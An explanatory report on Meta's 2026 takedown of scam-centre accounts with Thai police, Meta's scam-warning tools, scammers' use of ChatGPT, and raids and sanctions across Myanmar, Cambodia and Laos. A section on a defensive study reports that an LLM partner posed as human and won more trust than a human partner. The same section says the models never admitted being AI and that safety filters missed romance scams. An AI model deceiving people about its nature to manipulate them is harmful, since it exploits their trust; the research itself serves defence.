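Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) offers a way to make the distinction more precise. It divides a scam into five stages, which Meta calls the Fraud Attack Chain:

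1. **Build infrastructure:** the scammers obtain devices, internet access, domains and ways to receive payment.
2. **Prepare digital assets:** they create, buy or steal online accounts and make them look genuine.
3. **Engage:** they contact people and win their trust.
4. **Execute:** they persuade a victim to hand over money, personal information or passwords.
5. **Clean up:** they launder the money, cover their tracks and reuse what they can.

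An account used to write to a victim in the third or fourth stage is clearly "involved in" the scam. A "supporting" account would be used at another stage, or to help run the compound. It might belong to someone who sells ready-made profiles, finds people willing to lend their bank accounts, or advertises false jobs. The Thai police are particularly interested in the job advertisements. Their regular work with Meta includes removing pages that recruit people for scam operations abroad, along with illegal gambling sites and predatory loan apps, according to *Thailand steps up its fight against online scams*, published by Thailand's Public Relations Department.

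Some of the 150,000 accounts were probably also being kept in reserve. Scammers sometimes leave a new account unused for months because older accounts look more trustworthy to users and automated checks. Meta's August report describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which the company believes somebody was storing for later use, though it did not connect them with the Bangkok operations. Meta has not published how many of the 150,000 were in reserve and how many were in conversation with targets, so it is unclear whether the operation mainly removed unused accounts or interrupted thousands of frauds.

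The category can also include people who are not criminals. Scammers steal accounts from ordinary users, and a stolen account that sends scam messages counts as "involved" no matter who opened it. A trafficked worker's own profile could also be included if it shares a device or an internet address with dozens of fraudulent ones.

Chofield's *Meta disables 150,000 accounts linked to Southeast Asia scam centers* describes the removed accounts in more detail, including recruitment posts, linked pages and advertising assets. These details appear to come from the threat report that Meta published on 11 March, the same day as the results. The case studies in that report cover 2025, so they illustrate the sort of network Meta targets but do not describe what it removed in March.

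It is also unclear which of Meta's services the accounts were on. CPO Magazine and Chofield name Facebook and Instagram, while TechChannel News mentions only Facebook. Meta gave no breakdown, and some could have been on WhatsApp. Meta claimed the whole total as its own, although the Thai government's reference to accounts "across various platforms" might suggest that other companies had removed some.

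AFP noted that the March figure was more than double the December pilot's 59,000. Unlike the March figure, the December figure included Pages and Groups as well as accounts, so the increase in accounts alone must have been larger. The March total was still modest for Meta, which in 2025 removed about as many scam-centre accounts from Facebook and Instagram every five days.

### Scam types and victims' countries

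AdNews reported that the operation particularly targeted digital arrest scams and cryptocurrency investment fraud. AFP and Axios also mention fake romances. None of the participants reported how many accounts were used for each type of fraud.

Meta said the centres had targeted people in the United States, Britain and countries across Asia and the Pacific. According to Mothership, the threat report ranks English speakers in the United States first among those targeted, followed by users in India, then Mandarin speakers in Singapore, China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, and then people in Japan and South Korea. Meta suggested this was because people in larger and richer markets have more money to lose, and because the compounds usually train workers to write in English or a major regional language. The ranking comes from Meta's broader investigations and may not match the accounts disabled in March.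 It is not known how many victims those accounts had reached or how much money the victims had lost.

### The 21 people arrested

The evidence for the number of arrests is somewhat better than for the account total, which only Meta can check. Meta, the ACSC and the Thai government all reported 21 arrests, and the police who made them are in a position to know.

Almost nothing else about the suspects is public. The official statements and the Thai and English coverage do not give their names, nationalities, charges or places of arrest, and there appear to be no reports of a trial or verdict. Meta wrote that the police had arrested the 21 "for their involvement in scam activity". Lee (2026), in *Meta teams up with global police to dismantle scam networks*, described them more carefully as people suspected of involvement. The Nation called them "key suspects", but gave no details showing how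 important they were.

The Thai police disclosed more in December, when they described the roles of their six suspects. There is no report of whether any of those six were among the 21.

The 21 people arrested probably included recruiters. The government's statement mentions a network of suspects that had deceived more than 300 Thais into working at scam centres near the border, and it presents the discovery of this network as a result of further investigation after the arrests. It does not explicitly say that any of the 21 belonged to the network.

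#### Who was within reach

Most of the centres are in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos, where Thai police cannot make arrests. They could arrest only people who lived in Thailand, worked there or were passing through.

Many of these people help the syndicates. Some recruit workers or drive them to the border, while others open bank accounts for stolen money or send equipment to the compounds. The Nation's *Police crackdown on ‘mule accounts’ aims to cut off 100-billion-baht scam network* describes how officers intercepted parcels containing large numbers of phones and bank passbooks on their way to Chinese "bosses" in neighbouring countries. Once the account holders had passed a facial recognition check, the accounts were ready to receive stolen money. Under Thai law, people who lend out such accounts face up to three years in prison, and those who recruit them face two to five years.

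Some scammers also work inside Thailand. In a separate case, the Australian Federal Police reported that Thai officers had found a scam centre in a six-bedroom house, with scripts and a spreadsheet listing thousands of potential Australian targets. Thirteen people faced charges in Bangkok. The police could search the house, seize its phones and arrest everyone in it, much more than they could do to a compound in Cambodia. The 21 may have included people from a similar site, but nothing published confirms this.

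The people arrested in March were probably mostly recruiters, money handlers and suppliers, with perhaps a few scammers based in Thailand. Such arrests can hurt a syndicate, especially if they remove a recruiter who supplied hundreds of workers. The March arrests are much less likely to have reached the people who own the compounds or keep most of the profits.

The border makes arrests harder but not impossible. In August 2026, an ACSC-led operation with Taiwan against a call-centre gang ended in the arrest of more than 20 Taiwanese suspects in Cambodia, according to Khaosod English's *Thailand, Taiwan join forces to bust transnational call scam gang* (2026). Nobody reported an arrest outside Thailand as a result of the March operation.

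The 21 arrests were also few by Thai standards. The Nation reported in June 2026 that a national campaign had led to the arrest of more than 29,000 suspects linked to scam networks in nine months, an average of over 100 a day. The 29,000 probably include many minor figures, and a few well-chosen arrests could matter more than hundreds of others, but the police have not disclosed who the 21 were.

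### The 300 trafficked Thais

The Nation said in its headline summary that police had "rescued" more than 300 trafficking victims in the operation. But further down the article, it credited them with the "identification" of more than 300 Thais whom traffickers had forced to work in scam centres along the border.

The more than 300 trafficked Thais were almost certainly identified rather than rescued. The Thai government's statement mentions no rescue, only that investigators had discovered how many people one network had deceived. CPO Magazine wrote that the operation "revealed" that more than 300 Thais had been trafficked. Meta did not mention them, though it would probably have included the release of 300 captives in an announcement meant to show the operation's success.

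Police can identify a victim from a recruiter's phone, a list of names or a relative's complaint without knowing where that person is. Some of the 300 may already have come home, and may have been the witnesses who exposed the network. Others may still have been in a compound when the operation ended. No account gives a number for either group.

The accounts also differ on what happened to these Thais. The government said the network had "deceived" them into working at the centres, while The Nation described forced labour. The same person could have been both deceived and forced, but the government's wording does not establish that the centres held all 300 by force.

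### What the participants did not publish

Meta has not reported how many of the 150,000 accounts were disabled by mistake. Users can ask the company to review a decision, so it could have published the number of appeals and how many succeeded. An error rate of 1 percent, for example, would mean about 1,500 accounts wrongly disabled, though the real rate could be much lower or higher.

Meta also has not disclosed how many accounts came back after the March operation, or how quickly the same operators opened new ones. It routinely looks for returning networks, so it should have at least a partial answer. Meta acknowledged in its August report that "disruption displaces threats; it rarely eliminates them." It has not published an estimate of what replacing the accounts cost the syndicates.

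The participants did not report freezing or seizing any money, or returning any to victims. As in December, the published list of participants included no bank or cryptocurrency exchange. The ACSC indicated that it would next investigate financial trails to keep the syndicates from regrouping under new identities, but gave no target or date. At the May meeting in Washington, by contrast, US officials reported that companies had frozen more than $3.8 million in cryptocurrency.

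Meta has not said whether it warned the people who were talking to the disabled accounts. A prompt warning could stop a victim's next payment. Without one, a victim whose online partner vanishes may assume a technical fault and wait for a message from a new account, or carry on the conversation in another app.

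## AI in the scams and in Meta's defences

On 11 March 2026, the day it announced the results from Bangkok, Meta introduced three tools that warn Facebook, WhatsApp and Messenger users about possible scams. Each tool leaves the decision to the user, so it can help against scammers Meta has not found or does not suspect strongly enough to remove. AI does part of the checking. Scam centre workers had by then been using AI for well over a year, mostly to write and translate their messages.

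### Friend requests and linked devices

The Facebook tool checks friend requests for warning signs. Meta named two, having few mutual friends and a profile that gives a different country. The Next Web's *Meta rolls out new scam detection across WhatsApp, Messenger, and Facebook* adds a third, a recent joining date. The user sees an alert and can reject the request or block the account. The alert also appears when the user sends the request, which helps if a scammer has persuaded them to send it.

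"A different country" could mean two things. BGR's *3 New Tools Meta Just Added To Protect You From Scammers* interprets it as a mismatch between the country on the profile and the account holder's real location. Facebook, unlike an ordinary user, can estimate that location from the internet address, so people would learn something new from such an alert. If Meta only means that the two people live in different countries, the alert would also appear for relatives abroad.

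The tool probably needs no extra data from the phone, because Facebook already stores friend lists, profiles and joining dates. Meta was still testing it in March and has not published how many alerts users saw or how often the alerts were right. The tool may miss accounts that scammers have kept for months, which would not look new, and stolen accounts, which have real friends.

The WhatsApp tool protects against account theft. WhatsApp lets people use one account on several devices, which they link with a code. A scammer who tricks someone into linking the scammer's device can read recent messages and write to the victim's contacts in the victim's name. WhatsApp now shows a warning when "behavioral signals" make a linking request look suspicious. The warning includes where the request comes from, so a user in Toronto can see that a request came from Cambodia and reject it.

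Meta has not said which signals the check uses or published any results. The check should not need to read messages, since WhatsApp handles the linking request itself. It may also be easier to get right than the Facebook alert, because people often make new friends but rarely have an honest reason to link a device in a country they are not in.

### Messenger's two checks

The Messenger feature is older than the other two. Meta was already testing it in October 2025, according to Meta's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* (2025), and began extending it to more countries in March 2026.

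Software on the user's phone first checks messages from a new contact for common scam patterns, such as a suspicious job offer. No messages leave the phone at this stage. If the software finds a pattern, Messenger shows the user a warning and an option to send recent messages for an AI review. If the review also finds a likely scam, the user gets information about common scams and the option to block or report the account.

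The second check reduces privacy. According to a Meta support document quoted by The Hacker News (2025), messages shared for review "are no longer end-to-end encrypted". The document refers to messages the user has received, so Meta gets the other person's words without that person's agreement. This matters mainly when the warning is a false alarm and the other person is not a scammer.

It is unclear how many people have the feature switched on. The Hacker News reported that users had to enable it in their settings, but *Meta Enhances Messenger and WhatsApp With New Anti-Scam Protections* (Constantinescu, 2025) described a system that flags messages automatically. If users have to find the setting themselves, the feature will mostly reach people who are already wary of scams.

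### Why Meta warns instead of blocking

Meta has not published error rates for these tools, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose users start 1 million chats with new contacts and 1 percent of the chats are scams. A detector catches 90 percent of the scams and wrongly flags 2 percent of the genuine chats.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam chats | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
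| Genuine chats | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All chats | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

The detector raises 28,800 warnings, of which 9,000, or 31 percent, are correct. Most are false alarms, even though the detector rarely flags a genuine chat, because genuine chats outnumber scams 99 to 1.

If Messenger blocked every flagged chat, it would cut off 19,800 genuine conversations to stop 9,000 scams. A false warning takes only a moment of the user's time. The user may also have information the detector lacks, such as that they met the new contact at work last week. The warning is still useful, because a flagged chat has a 31 percent chance of being a scam, compared with 1 percent before it was flagged. That gives the user good reason to check who the other person is, but it hardly justifies ending the conversation for them.

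Reducing false alarms would help more than catching the remaining scams. If a detector caught every scam but flagged 2 percent of genuine chats, 34 percent of its warnings would be correct. If it caught 90 percent of scams but flagged only 0.1 percent of genuine chats, 90 percent of its warnings would be correct, and blocking would be much easier to defend. If scams were rarer, at one chat in a thousand, only about 4 percent of the original detector's warnings would be correct, and many users would probably learn to ignore them.

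A second check can remove many of the false alarms. If every warned user agreed to the AI review, and the review had the same error rates as the first check, it would confirm 8,100 of the scams and wrongly confirm 396 genuine chats. That means 95 percent of the chats it confirmed would be scams. The real improvement would be smaller, because some users would refuse to share their messages, and two systems reading the same messages tend to make some of the same mistakes.

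Victims can ignore a warning, and scammers give them reasons to. After WhatsApp banned the fake investment groups run by a network that probably operated from Cambodia, the scammers claimed that a competitor had falsely reported them. One of these messages reached an investigator at OpenAI, and OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes the case.

### Scam Alert on WhatsApp

In August 2026 Meta started a limited test of another optional warning, WhatsApp's Scam Alert. Its detection model runs entirely on the phone and checks messages from people who are not in the user's contacts. Meta trained the model on scam conversations that users had reported (Meta, 2026). When the model detects a likely scam, Scam Alert warns only the user, who can block the sender, report them or carry on. Users can also mark the chat as trusted to stop Scam Alert from flagging it again.

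Unlike the Messenger feature, Scam Alert does not need to send messages to Meta for a second check. Message content leaves the phone only if the user reports the chat, or marks it as trusted and agrees to share the last five messages received. The phone also sends counts of the warnings shown and of what the user did next. A protected system combines these counts across many phones and adds random noise, so Meta sees approximate totals that it cannot trace to anyone.

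Meta plans to use the totals to estimate false alarms. However, a victim who has grown fond of a scammer may mark the chat as trusted, in which case a correct warning would be counted as a false alarm. The totals also cannot be used to measure how many scams the model missed, because a missed scam produces no warning.

Meta also publishes the model so that outside researchers can confirm that it screens only for scams. This is a strong safeguard against misuse by Meta, although scammers can study the model too. Meta can send out new versions without waiting for users to update the app.

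WhatsApp began releasing Scam Alert more widely in December 2026, still as an optional feature (Pogorelec, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out Scam Alerts to flag scam-like messages from non-contacts*). It now pauses a suspicious chat and shows where the sender appears to be and which groups the two people share (Williams, 2026, *WhatsApp rolls out optional on-device Scam Alert to flag suspected scams*). The user has to make a choice before continuing, so the pause is a compromise between a warning and a block. The release covers "countries where English is widely spoken", so it may do little at first for the Mandarin, Japanese and Korean speakers whom the syndicates also target. Meta has not published an accuracy figure for Scam Alert either.

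### The Cambodian job scam of 2025

In the first half of 2025, scammers sent a text message offering high pay for very little work to apparently random British phone numbers. One of the numbers belonged to an OpenAI investigator. OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025) traces what happened to people who replied.

The text message led to a WhatsApp chat, and then to a "mentor" on Telegram. The mentor set simple tasks, such as liking TikTok videos, and told the target how much they had earned. The next task was to deposit cryptocurrency. One target was asked for just £20. The supposed wages were more than $5 per like, although some sellers charge less than $10 for a thousand likes.

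The scammers used ChatGPT mainly to translate incoming messages into Chinese and their own replies into the target's language. These languages included English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole. ChatGPT also wrote the opening text message, but the first messages on WhatsApp and Telegram did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, probably because the scammers sent everyone much the same greeting and did not need to write a new one.

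WhatsApp, Meta and OpenAI acted against the network together. Meta's *New WhatsApp Tools and Tips to Beat Messaging Scams* (2025) links it to a criminal scam centre in Cambodia, while OpenAI said only that it had "likely originated" there. The companies had good reason to share information, because WhatsApp cannot read its users' encrypted messages, but OpenAI could see both sides of a conversation when the scammers copied it into ChatGPT for translation. OpenAI's investigators found targets demanding refunds, which suggests that some had paid.

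OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts. Neither company's description of the case includes the number of accounts involved, the victims' total losses or any mention of arrests.

In 2026 a lead from WhatsApp in turn helped OpenAI find a larger operation, very likely in Cambodia and probably in or near Poipet. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the operation ran investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams. The scammers' messages suggested that they had been in contact with hundreds of targets and that some had lost thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not verify the losses.

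### What scam workers use AI for

OpenAI's reports are consistent, but they cover only the scammers it caught using its own products. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence from inside the compounds. Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in romance-baiting operations. Of the 145, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and the other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

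From late 2024 the researchers also asked interviewees about AI, and all 34 said that ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Managers told them to avoid Chinese models, for fear of surveillance by the Chinese government. These answers suggest that OpenAI's cases are not exceptions, but they do not prove that every scam centre uses AI, because the researchers found the interviewees through aid groups, survivor networks and field contacts.

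**Translation and chat** are the most common uses. Workers use a model to translate messages, improve their style or draft replies based on the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) had already described the same pattern in a Cambodian fake-job scam that used ChatGPT to translate between Urdu and English. Translation lets a syndicate target people whose language none of its workers speaks. The messages also lack the clumsy grammar that once gave many scammers away.

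One Cambodian network used translation to fake a group chat. A target who joined the group saw half a dozen people discussing investments, including an expert and several investors, some more confident than others. The scammers had written all the parts in Chinese and translated the whole conversation at once.

Scammers have used ChatGPT to write detailed biographies for fake profiles of investment experts, then to write messages in those experts' voices. The Poipet operation also generated pictures of forged passports, legal notices and share purchase confirmations, which could support either an investment scam or a "digital arrest" scam.

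Meta (2026) says it also uses AI to examine text, images and context for signs that an account is impersonating a celebrity or brand, and to look for links to copies of genuine websites. This helps less against a typical romance scammer, who pretends to be someone nobody has heard of. One survivor of a compound in Myawaddy had posed as a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The syndicate chose that business because most men would not ask about the details.

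**Altered faces and voices** help scammers get through the occasional video call. Gressel and colleagues classed the practice as routine, meaning that at least three quarters of the 34 interviewees reported it. The calls are usually short and are meant to convince a doubtful victim that the person in the photographs exists. Some operations use a human stand-in instead. The evidence comes mainly from the interviews, since the OpenAI cases involve text and still images.

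Managers also use AI to run the compounds. A centre that was very likely in Myanmar used ChatGPT to draw up schedules and assign desks and dormitory places. Users in the Poipet operation kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, and some of their conversations referred to detention and escape attempts.

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that most of the scammers it had caught were fitting AI into methods they already used. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it to commit them. OpenAI was estimating the benefits of its own product, and could count only the scam activity it recognised. The two uses are also hard to compare, because a scammer may send one translated message to thousands of people.

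### A week with a human and an AI partner

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI system could win a stranger's trust as well as a person could. The researchers told volunteers they would chat with two people over WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a program built on large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Both partners followed a plan based on real scammers' methods but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform.

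Of the 22 people who finished the study, 46 percent installed the app the AI partner recommended, against 18 percent for the human partner's. They also trusted the AI partner more overall. If the two partners were equally trusted, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time (p = 0.007). The differences were clearest in emotional trust and the feeling of connection. The AI's lead in reliability and trust online was too small to rule out chance.

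Participants sent the AI partner 70 to 80 percent of all their messages. One called its company "almost addictive". A few had suspected at some point that they were talking to an AI, but nearly all of them convinced themselves otherwise. When told that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly picked which one.

In a group of 22, the difference between 46 and 18 percent is only about six people. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, and most of the participants came from a university community. The two partners also recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so some people may simply have preferred one app.

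The human partners were a weak substitute for professional scammers. They were university recruits with six hours of training who chatted as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and may be beaten if they fail. The volunteers had agreed to talk every day, but most people never reply to a stranger's message. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings. The study shows that an AI system can build trust over a week with people who believe it is human, but it does not show whether AI would earn a syndicate more money than its present workers do.

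The language models in the trial, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, were also well behind those available by late 2026. Newer models might maintain a false identity more convincingly or refuse to do so more reliably. When the researchers told three companies' models to play a human character and then asked whether they were AI, none disclosed it in any test.

#### Why friendly messages are hard to detect

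The same researchers tested whether standard safety filters could recognise a romance scam before any request for money. They generated 250 artificial seven-day conversations and had human experts check a sample. Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 98 percent of a comparison set of fake tax demands but only 2 percent of the romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 19 percent of the romance scams, but the researchers found that all of these flags were for innocent remarks, so they put the true detection rate at zero.

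None of the three filters that Gressel and colleagues tested was designed to detect romance scams, and OpenAI's also missed the tax scams. Scam Alert, which Meta trained on real scam reports, may do much better. But a romance scam can consist of only kind messages for weeks. A detector that judges messages one at a time is more likely to catch a blunt job offer, which is also the example Meta gives for Messenger. The researchers recommend checking the whole conversation for signs such as rapidly growing intimacy followed by talk of money.

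### Whether AI is replacing forced workers

So far AI seems to increase workers' output rather than replace them. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI company to process the messages. Some centres were testing ways for one worker to handle several AI-written conversations at once, but fewer than 35 percent of the 34 interviewees mentioned this kind of automation. None described a scam that AI ran from start to finish.

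The Poipet operation is more recent evidence for this conclusion. Its members already used ChatGPT to generate conversations, but they also used it to create advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals and visas. This recruitment suggests that the syndicate could not leave the chatting entirely to software.

Much of the work could nevertheless be automated. In one Myanmar division of about 300 staff, 87 percent worked on finding targets and winning their trust, mostly through scripted text. The study's summary applies this percentage to scam labour in general, but the detailed staffing figures come from that division alone. Senior staff handled the last stage, when the victim pays, and the researchers expect people to keep doing this because a mistake there can waste weeks of work.

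Cost could soon stop being an obstacle to automation. The interviews ended in 2025, and Gressel and colleagues expected falling prices to make automation more attractive. They also expected police pressure to encourage it, since software needs no dormitories and syndicates can move software without smuggling anyone across a border. Syndicates might then hold fewer people in compounds, but a raid on a compound would also stop less of the fraud.

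## Raids, prosecutions and sanctions in Cambodia, Myanmar and Laos

Between October 2025 and December 2026, Myanmar's army, the Cambodian government and the Lao police raided scam centres, while the United States charged some of their operators and froze the property of some of their owners.

### Myanmar

#### The raid on KK Park

KK Park lies near Myawaddy, just across the border from Thailand. In mid-October 2025 Myanmar's army was driving Karen rebels and their allies out of the surrounding area. Eleven Media's *Tatmadaw regains control of KNU/KNLA and PDF strongholds* reports that the army retook one camp on 17 October and another the next day, and that soldiers entered KK Park during the same offensive. The ruling junta said that its forces had "cleared" the compound, released more than 2,000 workers and confiscated 30 Starlink terminals, according to the BBC's *Notorious cyber scam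 hub linked to Chinese mafia raided*. The Jakarta Post commentary *Myanmar's border raid and the scam war* (2025) argues that the army had presented a battlefield gain as a scam raid, and the order of events supports this view.

Many of the people inside KK Park got away. Witnesses said the Karen Border Guard Force, a militia allied with the army, opened the gates and drove workers and scam operators towards Myawaddy in trucks, according to Transborder News' *Myanmar military stages ‘scammer crackdown show’ in KK Park* (2025). Others crossed the river into Thailand, where officials had counted more than 1,667 arrivals by 23 October. Some estimates put KK Park's workforce in the tens of thousands. Nobody knew where most of the workers had gone, according to an AP report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. Four people who fled told AP that some workers had followed their bosses to other sites.

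The 30 terminals the soldiers seized were also a small part of the equipment in use. Myanmar Witness, a project that verifies images from the conflict, linked the raid to the shutdown of more than 2,500 Starlink devices in Myanmar, over 80 times as many, according to BNI's *Myanmar Witness releases report on KK Park scam centre raid*. The project also confirmed that some of the army's photographs came from inside KK Park.

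The army then began to demolish the compound. It claimed to have destroyed more than 101 of about 140 buildings, according to MoeMaKa's *Buildings in KK Park, One of the Cybercrime Hubs* (2025). AFP's *Images show Myanmar scam hub, notorious in South-East Asia, largely standing* (2025) reported damage to around 100 buildings, only about a quarter of the complex, in satellite images taken up to 9 November. The two counts are similar, but AFP's proportion implies a site of some 400 buildings, so the junta had probably left much of KK Park out of its total. Demolition continued, but the American documentary series Frontline reported that most of the buildings were still wholly or partly intact on 4 December.

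The junta promised in November to eradicate the scams and sent its forces to Shwe Kokko next. Other centres kept operating throughout, according to PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*. Jay Kritiya, who coordinates a network of groups that help trafficking victims, argued that destroying buildings achieves little unless the authorities also jail the heads of the syndicates and seize their money.

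#### The militias that protect the compounds

The army has a reason to avoid a thorough campaign, because some of its allies get part of their income from the scam centres. One is the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army (DKBA), which the US Treasury sanctioned on the day the Strike Force was launched. A DKBA brigadier general controls the Tai Chang compound, according to The Record, and DKBA soldiers have been filmed beating handcuffed workers there. The Treasury had sanctioned a second militia, the Karen National Army, earlier in 2025 over the scam centres at Shwe Kokko.

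A militia in the hills of Karen State probably has few American assets or business partners to lose through sanctions. The November sanctions also named two companies, Trans Asia and Troth Star, and a Thai citizen, Chamu Sawang, whom the Treasury accused of linking the militias with Chinese crime groups. Trans Asia had signed land leases for compounds including KK Park. Businesses like these may suffer more because they need banks and suppliers outside Myanmar.

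Investigators learned much more from the Shunda compound at Min Let Pan, which the Karen National Liberation Army, a group fighting the junta, seized in November 2025. The FBI sent staff to Thailand, where they worked with the ACSC to examine more than 8,000 phones and 1,500 computers from the site and interviewed dozens of former workers. No similar evidence from KK Park appears to have been reported.

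### Cambodia

#### The Prince Group case

Prince Holding Group was one of Cambodia's largest conglomerates, with businesses in property, finance and consumer goods. Its founder, Chen Zhi, was born in China, became a Cambodian citizen and advised Prime Minister Hun Manet and his father and predecessor, Hun Sen. On 14 October 2025 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment charging Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged that he had run forced-labour scam compounds across Cambodia. They also sought forfeiture of about $15 billion in bitcoin, the largest such action in the Justice Department's history, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

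Chen's lawyers deny wrongdoing and were still fighting the case in US courts in June 2026, according to a report for the American broadcaster NPR, *Cambodia cracked down on scams costing Americans billions* (Mahtani, 2026).

The U.S. Treasury and the British government imposed sanctions on the same day. The Treasury's list covered Prince Group and 146 associates, including 117 businesses. The Treasury said most of the businesses were offshore shell companies with no apparent real activity.

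Chen has not appeared in an American court. Cambodia revoked his citizenship in December, then arrested him and two other Chinese nationals at Beijing's request and sent them to China on 6 January 2026, according to The Star's *China accuses extradited billionaire Chen Zhi of running a crime network* (2026). In April, Cambodia also handed over Li Xiong, the former chairman of Huione Group, a financial business that the Treasury accuses of laundering scam proceeds. Chinese state media called Li a core member of Chen's gang, Sasipornkarn reported in *Cambodia* (2026).

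Chinese authorities formally arrested Chen on 6 July. Prosecutors later dropped a count of concealing criminal proceeds and added copyright infringement and intentional injury. The injury charge can carry the death penalty, according to *China charges alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi with intentional injury* (Zhang, 2026). No trial appears to have been reported since then. The United States still wants Chen, but it has no extradition treaty with China and little chance of questioning him about the money.

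In June 2026 the Treasury sanctioned another nine people and 26 companies linked to Prince Group. One was Hu Xiaowei, described as Chen's second-in-command, whom Japanese police had recently arrested in Osaka, according to OCCRP's *US Slaps New Round of Sanctions on Cambodia’s Prince Group*. The Treasury had already sanctioned Hu in October, but under only one of his aliases. Banks screen customers by name, so he may have been able to keep using accounts in his other names for eight months. Huione had also tried to get around its exclusion from the US financial system, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. The Treasury proposed extending the ban to a related payment company and any successor.

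#### The departures of January 2026

Within weeks of Chen's extradition, thousands of people left Cambodia's compounds. Amnesty International estimated that people had escaped or been released from at least 17 sites, according to Arab News' *Southeast Asian countries repatriate nationals from Cambodia as thousands flee scam centers*.

The police seem to have played a small part in the departures. Newsday reported that Amnesty had verified 15 videos and images of people leaving and interviewed 35 victims, many of whom said the Cambodian authorities had not been involved. The operators had probably decided to empty the buildings before the police came. The government said it had deported 1,620 foreigners linked to scams that month.

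The Cambodian government later reported that more than 210,000 suspected foreign scammers had left the country voluntarily, according to the German broadcaster DW. That is more than twice the 100,000 people the UN human rights office thought might be working under coercion in Cambodia in 2023. The UN estimate may have been much too low, or the government may have counted many foreigners who had nothing to do with scams.

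#### What the government counted

Cambodia's government began its campaign in July 2025. In March 2026 parliament passed a law with sentences of up to life in prison for running online scams, and the government promised to close every centre by the end of April. On 28 August it announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale scam operations, according to ABC News' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026). It updated its figures in November, according to Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026).

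| Total since July 2025 | By 20 August 2026 | By the end of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam locations | 793 investigated, 624 raided | 972 subject to a "crackdown" |
| Suspects in pre-trial detention | 3,477 | 5,032 |
| Foreigners sent home | 58,266 | 23,760 |

The last row cannot be right as it stands, because a running total cannot fall. The officials may have used different categories. In August they spoke of people "rescued and deported", which could include people they left out of the November count. The interior ministry has also been inconsistent. Its spokesman, Touch Sokhak, told NPR that the authorities had rescued "hundreds of thousands" of scam workers but told Australia's ABC "tens of thousands", according to Island Times' *Two thirds of scam compounds bypassed in Cambodia's crackdown, Amnesty finds*.

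The other rows are hard to reconcile with the claim of eradication. The number of suspects in pre-trial detention rose by 1,555 in the ten weeks after 20 August, and the number of locations rose by at least 179. Police may have been clearing up old cases or pursuing small groups, since the government claimed only to have ended large-scale operations. Outsiders could not check this because the government had not published a full list of the sites it had raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026).

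#### What others found

Amnesty International's *Cambodia* (2026), published in June, reported evidence of state intervention at only 24 of the 86 compounds on Amnesty's own list. It reported mass releases or escapes at another seven. The other 55, or 64 percent, showed no sign of state intervention or of mass releases or escapes. Amnesty may have missed some raids, and its interviews ended in April, so these figures do not disprove what the government claimed in August.

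Survivors described managers who knew that police were coming and moved everyone out by bus, which matches what others had told OHCHR. Amnesty found that people at three compounds had suffered abuse after police intervened. At one compound in Prey Veng province, survivors said that police came regularly to drink coffee with the managers and remove dead bodies, but arrested nobody during the campaign. Julia Dickson, of the Washington think tank CSIS, told the Miami Herald that most of the crackdowns still looked "quite performative".

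Touch Sokhak dismissed such criticism as a "political narrative". Some outside evidence supports the government. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese group that helps trafficking victims, told AP that calls for help from Cambodia had fallen drastically but not stopped. Many compounds had clearly closed. But Mark Taylor, an anti-trafficking consultant, saw credible signs in August that large operations were still running and recruiting foreigners.

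The campaign has also mostly spared Cambodian landlords. In April 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned Kok An, a Cambodian senator, and 28 people and companies in his network. His company Crown Resorts owns casinos and other buildings in Poipet, Sihanoukville and Bavet that house scam centres, according to the department's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans*. He collects rent from the scam groups and supplies uniformed guards through another of his companies. By October, Cambodia had arrested hardly any of the powerful people the United States had linked to scams, according to The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026). Cambodia revoked 18 casino licences and suspended another ten, but Amnesty found that the state had approved a dozen casinos linked to scam compounds during the campaign.

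### Laos

Laos had acted earlier, mostly in Zhao Wei's Golden Triangle zone. The columnist Hutt (2024) pointed out that the Laotian scam industry was until recently concentrated there, while in Cambodia and Myanmar many syndicates operate throughout each country. In August 2024 the authorities told scammers to leave the zone by the 25th, according to The Diplomat's *Laos Issues Ultimatum to Golden Triangle Scam Operators* (2024). Security forces had already arrested nearly 800 people there before the deadline, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Laos arrests nearly 800 over cyber scam network* (2024). Because the deadline was public, it also gave those who had not been arrested time to leave.

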